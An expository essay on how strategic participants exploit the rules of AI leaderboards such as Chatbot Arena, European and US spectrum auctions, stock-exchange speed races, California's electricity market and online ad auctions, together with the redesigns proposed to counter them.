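*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena's organizers had let a few developers test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they supported their case with an experiment. Two identical copies of one model that they submitted scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a gap that size was not unusual. Two different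 versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

A developer can exploit this kind of luck by testing several copies of a model and using the best score. If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. Some of this inflation exists even when nobody is gaming the metric. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the top model on a leaderboard has probably been lucky as well as good, and estimates that halving the overstatement in its score takes about four times as many test tasks.

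Developers can also learn what Arena's visitors like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had received 30% combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to the leaderboard.

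Their proposed rules include publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to a few private variants at a time, such as three. But publishing every score isn't enough. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can gain by submitting copies of a model even when every copy is public, because the developer benefits from its highest-ranked model and each copy is another chance at a lucky score. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The scores are so close together that the top model would beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time.

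Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models before the results are known. If a model then outscores one that its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers its score to match. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies and ranks copy A first. If A scores 1,052 and B scores 1,069, B's score drops to 1,052. If A scores 1,069 and B scores 1,052, both scores stay the same. In both cases, the developer's best score is whatever A got, so it gains nothing from submitting B. This works even if nobody running the leaderboard knows that the two models are copies. The machine-learning conference ICML has used a related idea in peer review, asking authors to rank their own papers.

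The rule has weaknesses. A developer whose closed model is slightly better than its open one might care most about winning the ranking of open models. It would then have a reason to rank the open model first, so that bad luck for the closed model couldn't hurt the open one. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each ranking, which removes that reason.

Their guarantee is also only approximate, because adding any model changes the opponents that the others face. They prove that this effect becomes small when there are enough votes and the votes fit the leaderboard's statistical model, but it may be larger in practice. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model could raise another model by as many as 15 places, although 1 to 7 was more typical.

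### Giving every model the same preparation

Other leaderboards use a fixed set of questions instead of votes. A developer can train its model on similar questions, which raises the score without making the model much better at anything else. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats this as a game between developers.

Suppose developer A has a better model than developer B, first place is worth 10 more than second, and B can overtake A with extra training that costs 3. If neither does extra training, B gains 7 by starting. But A can then do just enough extra training to retake first place. That wastes B's effort, so B would rather stop, and then A has no reason to continue. The game has no Nash equilibrium in which each developer settles on a fixed amount of training. The two sellers with the star rating, by contrast, settle into a stable but bad outcome. Chen and colleagues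 prove that if the developers did settle, the ranking would be correct and nobody would do extra training, but they may never settle.

One proposed solution is for the leaderboard's operator to train every model on the same practice questions before testing it. Because training has diminishing returns, a developer then needs far more of it to overtake a rival. Chen and colleagues tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on a benchmark of commonsense questions. Without shared training, 18 additional training steps were enough to change the ranking, compared with 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps.

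The larger number is only a rough guide because Chen and colleagues extrapolated it far beyond the 3,000 steps they measured. They also used models from a single family and treated size as a stand-in for quality. Still, overtaking only has to take more effort than a higher place is worth. For the pair of models that was hardest to stabilize, they estimate that about 4 shared steps would be enough if a higher place were worth 1,000 steps of effort.

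If these results hold for other models, this is a good example of failure as a design choice. The operator doesn't have to know which model is best, detect cheating or control how much developers gain from a high rank, but it must pay for the training, and companies with closed models would have to allow it. The test also now partly measures how well a model learns from practice.

Combining many tests into one benchmark is another possible defense. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the tests as voters and the AI models as candidates, so training on a test resembles bribing a voter. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the cheapest set of tests to train on in order to win. This difficulty offers limited protection, because a developer can use any winning set it can afford.

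Small gaps between models make all of these problems worse, and the gaps seem to be shrinking. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the top of Arena's ranking had become more crowded, as developers improved most in the categories where they were behind. Yet developers kept their particular strengths, and usage became more spread out across companies. Two models with nearly the same overall score may therefore differ in ways that matter to users. An operator can show these differences by publishing separate scores for tasks such as coding and mathematics, even when the overall ranking is mostly luck.

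## Do well-designed auctions hold up against strategic bidders?

Governments have auctioned radio spectrum since the 1990s, whereas leaderboard operators have had only a few years to learn how developers exploit their rules. Spectrum auctions involve billions of dollars, and bidders hire their own game theorists. Because similar companies have bought similar licenses under different rules, these auctions provide some of the best evidence on how much the rules matter.

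### The European 3G auctions

In 2000 and 2001, nine European countries auctioned licenses for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. Revenue ranged from 20 to 650 euros per inhabitant. According to *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001), most analysts had assumed that the licenses were worth about the same per inhabitant across Western Europe.

| Country | Date | For sale | Bidders | Euros per head |
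| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | March–April 2000 | 5 licenses | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 licenses | 6 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 12 blocks | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 licenses | 6 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 12 blocks | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 licenses | 4 | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 licenses | 3 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 licenses | 3 | 45 |
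| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 licenses | 5 | 95 |

The six auctions in 2000 were all ascending, so prices rose until nobody wanted to bid more. When one item is for sale in an ascending auction, a bidder does best by staying in until the price reaches what the item is worth to it, much as honest bidding is best in Vickrey's auction. But that result assumes a fixed set of bidders. Klemperer argues that attracting enough bidders and preventing collusion matter most in practice.

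Suppose a license is worth 100 to an established operator and 80 to a newcomer, and preparing a bid costs 2. In an ascending auction, the operator can always outbid the newcomer, so the newcomer doesn't bid and the operator pays the minimum price. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, the operator might bid only 70 to get a bargain. The newcomer can then win with 75 and make a profit of 3 after the cost of preparing its bid. The seller earns more, but the license goes to the company that values it less.

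Britain had four established operators and five licenses, so at least one newcomer was sure to win, and nine newcomers entered. The Netherlands copied the format but had five operators for five licenses. The strongest potential newcomers partnered with the operators, which left one outsider, Versatel. It quit after the operator Telfort threatened to sue it for damages if it kept bidding. The government did nothing, and Klemperer (2002) notes in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that it is hard to punish a bidder when excluding it would end the auction immediately. This is Hurwicz's problem of enforcement, since the auction's designers had not planned for the threat, which was a move in the true game.

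The Swiss government let companies agree on joint bids until the last moment. In the week before the auction, the number of bidders fell from nine to four, and there were four licenses for sale. The bidders paid almost exactly the minimum price, about a thirtieth of what the British and German licenses had fetched per head.

Some of the variation came from timing. European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions, and some analysts cut their forecasts for Switzerland from 1,000 euros per head to between 400 and 600, still far above the 20 it raised. By 2001, analysts expected only about 50 euros per head. Belgium and Greece attracted no newcomers but got 45 by setting sensible minimum prices. Denmark had four licenses and four existing operators, the same awkward balance as the Netherlands, but it used sealed bids. A newcomer beat one of the operators,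 and the auction raised almost twice what most analysts had expected. Timing therefore seems to explain most of the gap in revenue between 2000 and 2001, and design much of the gap within each year.

Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, so he has a stake in this account. But he also predicted the Dutch problem in the Dutch press before that auction.

Timing also mattered because bidders learned from earlier auctions. In Germany, each company could compete for two or three of the twelve blocks. The two largest operators pushed the price up almost far enough to drive out a weaker rival, then gave up. All six winners ended up with two blocks each, at a much higher price than they could have paid at the start. Austria used the same design three months later. Its largest operator said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the other five companies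 were too, but would bid for a third if any of them did. The bidding ended soon after it began.

These low prices hurt taxpayers and helped phone companies, so they didn't necessarily reduce welfare if both groups count. Klemperer cares about revenue because raising the money through taxes instead costs the economy an estimated 17 to 56 cents per dollar. He could not assess whether the licenses went to the companies that valued them most.

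High prices can also be a sign that an auction has failed. In 2000, Turkey sold two telecom licenses in sequence and set the minimum price for the second at the price paid for the first. One company bid far more for the first license than it would have been worth with a competitor in the market. Nobody would pay that much for the second license, so the company had no competitor.

### Messages hidden in bids

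The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells many regional licenses at once. In its early auctions, bidding took place in rounds, everyone could see who had bid what, and all the licenses stayed open until bidding had stopped on every one.

In an FCC auction that began in 1996, the phone companies US West and McLeod were both bidding for Rochester, Minnesota, which was number 378 on the FCC's list of markets. US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, and $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod had the highest bids. Most bids were in round thousands, so the last three digits were easy to interpret as a demand to leave market 378 alone. McLeod raised its offers by $58,000 and $13,000 to retake the two Iowa licenses and stopped bidding for Rochester. The Iowa bids cost US West nothing because McLeod outbid it for both licenses.

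The auction's rounds worked like repeated play in the folk theorem, because each company could see what the other had done and punish it in the next round.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) found that 6 of the 153 bidders regularly used such tactics and won about 40% of the spectrum. The direct losses look small. The paper's regression estimates suggest that the licenses bidders won after retaliating sold for $12 million to $18 million less than expected, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. But successful threats don't have to be carried out, so they may also have lowered prices in markets where nobody retaliated. On the two blocks of spectrum open to companies of any size, the six paid about $3.06 per inhabitant and other bidders paid $4.41, after adjusting for differences between markets. The gap was smaller on the third block, where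 competition was stronger. The six may also have paid less for other reasons, and Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence of signaling circumstantial.

The FCC responded with "click-box" bidding, in which bidders choose from a short menu of amounts instead of typing a number. This made coded digits impossible, but bidders could still retaliate. In 2006, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii. T-Mobile retook Hawaii and, in the same round, bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had long been ahead and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid for Hawaii again.

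Bidders can also use opening bids to offer a rival a deal. In a German spectrum auction in 1999, Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz for five blocks and 20 million for the other five. New bids had to be at least 10% higher, and 18.18 plus 10% is almost exactly 20. T-Mobil understood this as a proposal that it take the first five blocks at 20 million and leave the other five to Mannesmann. It did so, and the auction closed after two rounds.

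In 2008 the FCC went further and hid the bidders' identities until the auction was over. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared this auction with the one in 2006. By their strictest definition, episodes of retaliation fell from 38 to 17 while the number of bids more than doubled, a drop from about 23 to 5 per 10,000 bids. Bidders in 2008 usually couldn't know whom they were retaliating against, so many of the 17 were probably coincidences, and some of the 38 may have been too. Bajari and Yeo also warn that the bidders and the industry had changed between the auctions, so the new rules may not explain the whole drop.

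Secrecy can make it harder for some bidders to raise money. MetroPCS, a smaller carrier, argued that its lenders were more willing to finance a bid when they could see that established companies wanted the same licenses.

Changing an auction's format can create new opportunities for strategic bidding. The combinatorial clock auction, which lets companies bid for packages of licenses, became popular for large spectrum sales. But *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?* (Levin and Skrzypacz, 2014) showed that it has equilibria in which companies bid for less than they want, and others in which they bid to hurt their rivals. The format has since become less popular, according to PolicyTracker's *Incentive auctions*.

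### Buying back television channels

The FCC's most ambitious design was the "incentive auction" of 2016 and 2017, in which the agency bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed spectrum to wireless carriers. Stations that didn't sell had to fit into the remaining channels without interfering with each other, which meant satisfying more than a million constraints.

VCG was impractical here, because nobody could exactly compute the two totals behind each payment. Milgrom and Segal (2019), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, calculate that with 2,000 stations, an error of 1% in one total would change a payment by 20 times the value of an average station. They were on the team that advised the FCC, which chose a descending clock instead:

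- The FCC offers each station a high price for its license and then lowers the offers round by round.
- A station can quit whenever its offer falls. It then stays on the air, and the FCC guarantees it a channel.
- Before lowering an offer, the FCC checks that it could still find a channel for that station. If it can't, it freezes the offer, and the station sells at that price.

Suppose a station is worth $50 million to its owner. The owner has no reason to quit while the offer is $60 million, since they can quit later, and no reason to stay once it drops below $50 million, since offers never rise. The owner can see this without understanding how the FCC computes prices, and even without trusting the FCC to follow its own rules. The case for bidding honestly in a sealed-bid Vickrey auction is less obvious, and people in experiments often fail to do so.

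With the clock auction, the FCC doesn't always buy the best set of stations. In simulations of a smaller version of the problem, the value lost from stations going off the air averaged about 5% above the minimum. The FCC also paid 24% less on average than it would have under Vickrey's rules.

If the stations wanted more than the carriers would pay, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it was trying to clear and continued. This happened three times:

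| Spectrum to clear (megahertz) | Stations' price ($ billion) | Carriers' offer ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 84 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

In the end, 175 stations gave up their licenses or moved to less valuable channels, and the US Treasury received more than $7 billion.

The proof that honest bidding is best assumes that each bidder owns one station. Before the auction, private equity firms had bought dozens of stations, and many other companies already owned several. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) shows why owning several stations matters, using an example with three stations and one remaining channel. One firm owns stations worth 100 and 300, and another owns a station worth 500. The clock price starts at 900.

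If everyone bids honestly, the station worth 500 quits when the offer reaches 500 and takes the channel. The other two sell for 500 each, and their owner gains 600. But if that owner withdraws its station worth 300 at the start, that station takes the channel, and the other two have to sell at 900. The owner now gains 800 from its one sale, and the rival gains 400. The government pays 1,800 instead of 1,000 and closes stations worth 600 instead of 400.

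Milgrom and Segal proved that no group of bidders can deviate so that every member is better off. Their result doesn't rule out this strategy, because the withdrawn station, taken alone, is worse off. A separate owner would have to be paid to take part, but here both stations have the same owner, so no payment is needed.

In simulations based on actual ownership, withholding raised payments to stations by 42.4% at the first target and 13.5% at the final one. Owners of single stations gained nearly as much as the owners who withheld. The set of stations sold hardly changed in value, so most of the harm was to taxpayers. These figures are rough, because the simulations predicted total payments of $2.8 billion at the final target and the real total was $10.1 billion. Using the actual list of participants raised the prediction to $4.8 billion and lowered the estimated effect of withholding to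 9.8%. Doraszelski and colleagues think their estimates are too low, because they mostly ignored owners who withheld a station in one city to raise prices in another.

The FCC already scored stations by the population they reached and the interference they caused, and offered higher prices to those with higher scores. Under the proposed remedy, an owner who withheld a station would also have to withhold all of their higher-scoring stations. This rule removed 71% to 89% of the increase in payments in the simulations, but it might have faced legal objections. PolicyTracker reports that the US later used an incentive auction successfully for another band.

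### Trading that rewards speed

Spectrum auctions are rare, and regulators can revise the rules between them. Stock exchanges run all day and process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this design is flawed.

Suppose a trading firm offers to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01. A related price then jumps in Chicago, and everyone can see that the share is now worth $100.11. The firm rushes to cancel its offer to sell while nine equally fast rivals rush to buy at $100.01. The exchange processes messages in the order they arrive, so nine times out of ten a rival gets there first and the firm loses 10 cents. To cover such losses, the firm keeps a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

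Each firm also has a reason to become slightly faster than the others. If they all speed up, their chances are the same as before, but they have spent money to get there. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time for data from about 16 milliseconds to 13.

Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together in an auction with a single price. Their example interval was one second in the 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the version published in 2015. With the shorter interval, a speed advantage of 0.1 milliseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval. If a firm fails to cancel its order in time, its nine rivals have to outbid each other, which pushes the price toward $100.11 and leaves little profit for the fastest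 firm.

To measure the problem, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) used messages from the London Stock Exchange that included failed attempts to trade or cancel, because ordinary trading data show only who won a race. They found about one race per minute for each large British stock. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The races cost investors about 0.005% of the amount traded, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Extrapolating from this one exchange, the researchers estimate a total cost of about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

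Large stock exchanges still trade continuously for most of the day, although many open and close with an auction. Some European trading venues run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second, alongside continuous trading. CoW Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading system, also settles orders in batches. But in 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading.

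The exchanges' incentives help explain this. In a talk for a16z crypto, part of a venture capital firm, Budish explained that modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose some of that income, and if its auctions attracted more traders, rivals could copy them. Investors and trading firms bear most of the costs of the race, but they don't set the rules.

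### California's electricity crisis

Withholding can do much more damage when buyers can't wait. In 1998, California opened a wholesale electricity market where the large utilities had to buy most of their power through daily auctions that paid all sellers the same price. The state had frozen the rates most households paid, so those households had no reason to use less power when wholesale prices rose.

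Suppose a company owns three power plants, each producing 100 megawatt-hours an hour at a cost of $30 per megawatt-hour. If all three run, the price is $50 and the company makes a profit of $6,000 an hour. If it closes one on the pretext of maintenance and the price rises to $120, the other two make $18,000 an hour. This is the same trick the television owner used, except that everybody needs the electricity at that moment.

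Spending in California's wholesale electricity market rose from $2.0 billion in the summer of 1999 to $9.0 billion in the summer of 2000. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak (2002) attributed 59% of the increase to market power and the rest to higher production costs and the profits that even a competitive market would have produced. The state had rolling blackouts in early 2001, and its largest utility filed for bankruptcy that April.

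Enron exploited the rules more directly. In one scheme, it collected payments for relieving a congested power line by scheduling power in the opposite direction. It then sent the power back to where it started on lines outside the grid operator's control, so the scheme relieved no congestion. Some of Enron's manipulation was illegal, although Manheim describes it as legal. The head of its western trading desk pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

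California had price caps, but traders could send power out of the state and sell it back at a price above the cap. In June 2001, federal regulators extended price limits to the whole western region, which made this much harder. Prices fell that summer, but mild weather, cheaper natural gas and the state's new long-term contracts also helped, so it is hard to say how much the rule change contributed.

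Britain also redesigned its electricity market in 2001, after its regulator concluded that generators were implicitly colluding in a single-price auction. The new rules paid each generator the price it had bid, so generators could no longer use extreme bids as costless threats. Klemperer thought this would make collusion harder but not necessarily end it, because the same companies bid against each other so often. The new rules might also discourage small companies from entering.

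### How well redesign worked

Better rules usually helped in these cases, but most of them stopped a particular tactic without removing the incentive behind it. Click boxes ended coded bids, but bidders kept retaliating with ordinary ones. Some designs also stopped working quickly. The German 3G format worked once and then failed in Austria within three months, and the British format failed in the Netherlands almost immediately because the number of operators was different. The incentive auction had the most careful theory behind it, but owners of several stations could still exploit it. The simulated losses were modest, though, compared with California's.

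The FCC had advantages that many rule-setters lack. It could study every bid afterward, change the rules before the next auction, and count on political pressure to do so when prices were low. Stock exchanges have the data and the power to change their rules, but less incentive. Even a motivated rule-setter needs enough competing bidders, and the Swiss government had lost most of its bidders before its auction began.

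## Advertising auctions: automated bidders and an auctioneer with its own interests

The FCC could spend years planning a single auction, whereas online advertising companies run billions a day, one almost every time somebody searches the web or opens a news page. Bidders therefore get many chances to find weaknesses in the rules, and many now leave the bidding to software. The auctioneers are private companies that keep part of the money, so they may change the rules for reasons unrelated to welfare.

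### Search ads and the second price

In the late 1990s the search company GoTo.com, later called Overture, began auctioning places in its search results. The highest bidder got the top place and paid its own bid for every click. Advertisers could see each other's bids and change their own at any time.

Suppose a results page has two advertising slots, one that gets 100 clicks a day and a lower one that gets 60. A click is worth 10 to advertiser A, 7 to B and 4 to C. C can't profitably bid more than 4, so B can hold the lower slot for just over 4 a click and earn about 180 a day. A needs to bid only a cent more than B to take the top slot. But at that price the top slot would earn B almost 300, so B outbids A by a cent, A outbids B in turn, and the bids keep rising. At 5.20 the top slot would earn B only 180, about what the lower slot earns at just over 4, so B drops back to that bid. A then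 lowers its bid to just above B's, and the cycle repeats.

Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern in Overture's records. In *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2007), they estimated that preventing such behavior might have raised Overture's search advertising revenue by over 60% in the year from June 2002. The cycles also reduce the two slots' total value to the advertisers, from 1,420 a day when A is on top to 1,300 when B is.

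In 2002 Google adopted the generalized second-price (GSP) auction for its search ads. The highest bidder still gets the top slot, but each winner pays the next-highest bid. A no longer saves money by following B down, because A's bid doesn't set A's price. When there is more than one slot, GSP doesn't make honest bidding the best strategy, even though its rule looks like Vickrey's. The table shows what A earns if B and C bid honestly.

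| Rule | A bids 10 | A bids 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | Top slot, pays 700, earns 300 | Lower slot, pays 240, earns 360 |
| VCG | Top slot, pays 520, earns 480 | Lower slot, pays 240, earns 360 |

Under GSP, A does better by shading its bid, or bidding less than a click is worth. A loses 40 clicks but pays 4 instead of 7 for each of the remaining 60. Under VCG, A pays for the harm it does to the other bidders. Without A, B would get 100 clicks worth 700 and C would get 60 worth 240, for a total of 940. With A on top, B gets clicks worth 420 and C gets nothing, so A pays the difference, 520. B pays 240 for keeping C out of the lower slot. If A drops to the lower slot, it pays 280 less but loses clicks worth 400.

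GSP can still produce the VCG outcome. If A bids 10, B bids 5.20 and C bids 4, no bidder gains by changing its bid, and the winners pay 520 and 240. But bids of 5 from A, 7 from B and 4 from C are also an equilibrium. B then gets the top slot, and A doesn't outbid B because the slot would cost A 7 a click. That equilibrium keeps 92% of the attainable welfare. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier bound of 1.282 on the price of anarchy when bidders settle on fixed bids, so GSP keeps at least 78% of the attainable welfare if nobody bids above its value. Google and Microsoft's Bing use GSP for search ads, while Facebook uses VCG.

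### Display ads return to the first price

Banner ads on news sites went in the opposite direction. Exchanges used to sell each view of an ad in a second-price auction while the page loaded. The second-price format worked less well once publishers began asking several exchanges for offers at the same time, a practice called header bidding.

Suppose two bidders on one exchange value an ad view at 10 and 4, and two on another exchange value it at 6 and 5. Each exchange runs its own second-price auction and offers the publisher the resulting price. The publisher gets offers of 4 and 5 and takes the 5, so the bidder who values the view at 10 loses. An exchange that runs a first-price auction, which charges winners their full bids, can pass those bids on and win more often. Most exchanges switched to first-price auctions in the late 2010s, and Google's followed in 2019.

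Shumpei Goke and colleagues (2022) found in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* that revenue per ad sold jumped by 35% to 75% when publishers switched to first-price auctions, then fell back as bidders learned to shade their bids. Bidding cycles like Overture's were less of a risk on these exchanges, because bids are sealed and each ad view is for sale only once.

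### What an autobidder is trying to do

Vickrey's proof assumes that a bidder wants to maximize value minus payment. Many advertisers now tell an autobidder to maximize value instead, as long as every dollar spent brings in at least a target amount. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) cites industry data suggesting that more than 70% of advertisers on platforms such as Google depend on automated bidding.

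A return target applies to total spending, so a bargain on one ad can offset a bad deal on another. Suppose a camping shop and a shoe shop both have a target of $1 of value per dollar spent. An ad next to a search for "tents" is worth $100 to the camping shop and nothing to the shoe shop. An ad next to a search for "running shoes" is worth $1 to the camping shop and $100 to the shoe shop. If both bid honestly in second-price auctions, each shop wins the ad it values most, for a total value of $200, and the camping shop pays nothing for its ad.

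Its autobidder can do better by its own standard. If it multiplies all its bids by 101, it bids $101 for "running shoes", wins, and pays the shoe shop's bid of $100. It now has $101 of value for $100 of spending, which meets the target. The shoe shop can't win the search back without paying $101 for something worth $100. Welfare falls from $200 to $101.

The camping shop's profit also falls, from $100 to $1. The autobidder followed its instructions, but if the owner wanted profit, the return target was a poor proxy for it. An owner who wanted to grow as much as possible without losing money would be satisfied.

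### Why at least half the value survives

The example is almost as bad as things can get under these assumptions. To see why, let *W* be the welfare of the advertisers and the auctioneer together, *R* the auctioneer's revenue and *W*\* the highest attainable welfare. Assume that each autobidder multiplies all its values by a single number to get its bids, and that every target is 1. (Higher targets give the same result if each advertiser's values are first divided by its target.)

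An autobidder never needs to bid below value. Honest bids can't cost more than the ads are worth, so they always meet the target, and lower bids only win fewer ads. Now consider any one search:

- If the advertiser who values it most wins, the search adds as much welfare as it can.
- If someone else wins, the price is at least the bid of the advertiser who values it most, and that bid is at least the advertiser's value. The revenue alone therefore equals or exceeds the highest attainable welfare from that search.

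In both cases, welfare plus revenue is at least the best attainable welfare. Summing over all searches gives *W* + *R* ≥ *W*\*. The return targets prevent advertisers from spending more in total than the value they receive, so *R* ≤ *W*. Therefore 2*W* ≥ *W*\*, which means welfare is at least half of the best attainable. In the example, *W* is 101, *R* is 100 and their sum is just above 200.

Dütting and colleagues proved the same bound for GSP and VCG auctions in which one advertiser can win several slots for different products. This case is harder because an advertiser's products don't raise each other's prices, so an advertiser that wins several slots might pay very little. The proof relies on the single multiplier, which keeps each advertiser's products in their true order. So if a product wins a slot it shouldn't have, the product it displaced belongs to another advertiser, whose bid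 still helps set the price.

The bound is tight for both auctions, so no better guarantee is possible under these assumptions. It also depends on each autobidder using a single multiplier for all its bids. Dütting and colleagues note that if autobidders can scale each bid separately, GSP may lose nearly all of the attainable welfare.

### Budgets and the search for a better equilibrium

Budgets change how much welfare an auction can lose. Kroll and colleagues measure liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. They assume that bidders maximize value minus payment, and their bounds cover the long-run results of learning algorithms whose regret shrinks to zero. The worst-case price of anarchy is 2 for second-price auctions, 2.188 for first-price auctions and 2.582 for GSP, so the auctions keep at least 50%, 46% and 39% of the attainable liquid welfare. The figures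 for second-price auctions and GSP also assume that nobody overbids.

For GSP with budgets, an earlier bound was exactly 2 when bidders settle on fixed bids. Learning bidders can therefore do worse than bidders who have stopped adjusting. The bidders' objective matters even more. Kroll and colleagues cite a result that the loss has no limit in first-price auctions if bidders with budgets maximize value and use a single multiplier. In the same auctions, bidders who also use a single multiplier but maximize value minus payment keep at least 46%. The design of the autobidder can therefore affect welfare as much as the design of the auction.

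Most sets of bidders won't come close to the worst case, and a platform could try to steer them toward a better equilibrium when there is one. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding such an equilibrium is computationally hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find an equilibrium with noticeably more than half the welfare of the best one. Even deciding whether any equilibrium keeps, say, 51% of the attainable welfare is NP-hard. The proof uses bidders arranged to make the problem difficult, so a real platform may face easier cases.

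If a platform can estimate each advertiser's value, it can use the estimates to set minimum prices. Santiago Balseiro and colleagues showed in 2021 that minimum prices between half and all of each advertiser's value raise the guaranteed share from 50% to 75%. If the camping shop has to pay $50 for each "tents" search, it has only half as much surplus to spend, so over many searches it can afford to take only about half of the "running shoes" searches from the shoe shop.

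Minimum prices also raise revenue, so a platform has a reason to use them even if it doesn't care about welfare. But a platform that cares only about revenue may set them too high and leave some ad space unsold.

### Can bidders trust the price?

Advertisers in a second-price auction usually have to trust the auctioneer to report the second price truthfully. An open auction with rising bids would solve this, but bidding in many rounds is impractical when an ad has to appear before the page finishes loading. Akbarpour and Li's trilemma then leaves a choice between an auction in which bidders can safely be honest and one in which the auctioneer has no reason to cheat.

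Display exchanges chose credibility when they moved to first-price auctions, but bidders now have to estimate how much to shade.

Search ads still have the opposite problem. In a US case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had monopoly power over the text ads beside search results and had used it to raise prices. One method was "squashing", which meant raising the runner-up's quality rating. Google ranks ads by predicted quality as well as bid, so a higher rating for the runner-up raises the price the winner pays. Suppose A bids 10, B bids 7 and their ads have equal ratings, so A pays 7. If Google raises B's rating by a fifth, A pays 8.40. Google can do this without inventing a bid, and A can't tell whether B's ad really improved.

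### Google on every side of the auction

Akbarpour and Li's definition of credibility also assumes that the auctioneer wants only revenue from the auction it is running. Google's display business had other interests. Its DFP software managed ad space for publishers, its AdX exchange ran auctions, and its AdWords tool, now called Google Ads, bid for advertisers.

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers (such as DFP) and ad exchanges, and had illegally tied DFP to AdX. She rejected a third claim, about advertiser ad networks. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, she found that AdX had kept a 20% share of sales for more than a decade, and she cited an estimate that Google served 91% of publisher ad server impressions worldwide in 2022.

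Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, names three of the policies that strengthened Google's position. They worked roughly like this:

- **First Look:** AdX could buy an ad space before rival exchanges made live bids. Suppose the publisher's minimum price was $1, an AdX bidder offered $1.20 and a bidder elsewhere would have paid $3. AdX took the space and kept 24 cents. It would have earned nothing from the $3 sale, which was better for the publisher.
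- **Last Look:** Once publishers used header bidding, AdX could see the best outside offer before its own auction. If that offer was $3, an AdX bidder willing to pay $5 could win for about $3.01. Rival exchanges won mainly the spaces that AdX's bidders didn't want at that price.
- **Unified Pricing Rules:** Publishers could offset these advantages by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. From 2019, Google no longer let them do so.

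A first-price rule doesn't protect against such policies. No winning bidder pays more than it bid, but the losses fall on publishers, rival exchanges and the bidders who use those exchanges. Google said in its remedies proposal that it had phased out First Look and Last Look years earlier, and offered to drop the pricing rules for open-web display ads.

### Changing the conduct or changing the owner

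The US government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning ad in DFP and, if necessary, later sell the rest of DFP. In its trial brief, the Department of Justice (2025) identified the common control of DFP, AdX and AdWords as the root of the problem. It argued in another filing that rules about conduct alone would require Google to act against its economic incentives under court supervision.

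On September 2, 2026, Brinkema rejected all three proposals. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed". According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, she had said at closing arguments that conduct rules could take effect during an appeal, while a sale would probably be harder to enforce.

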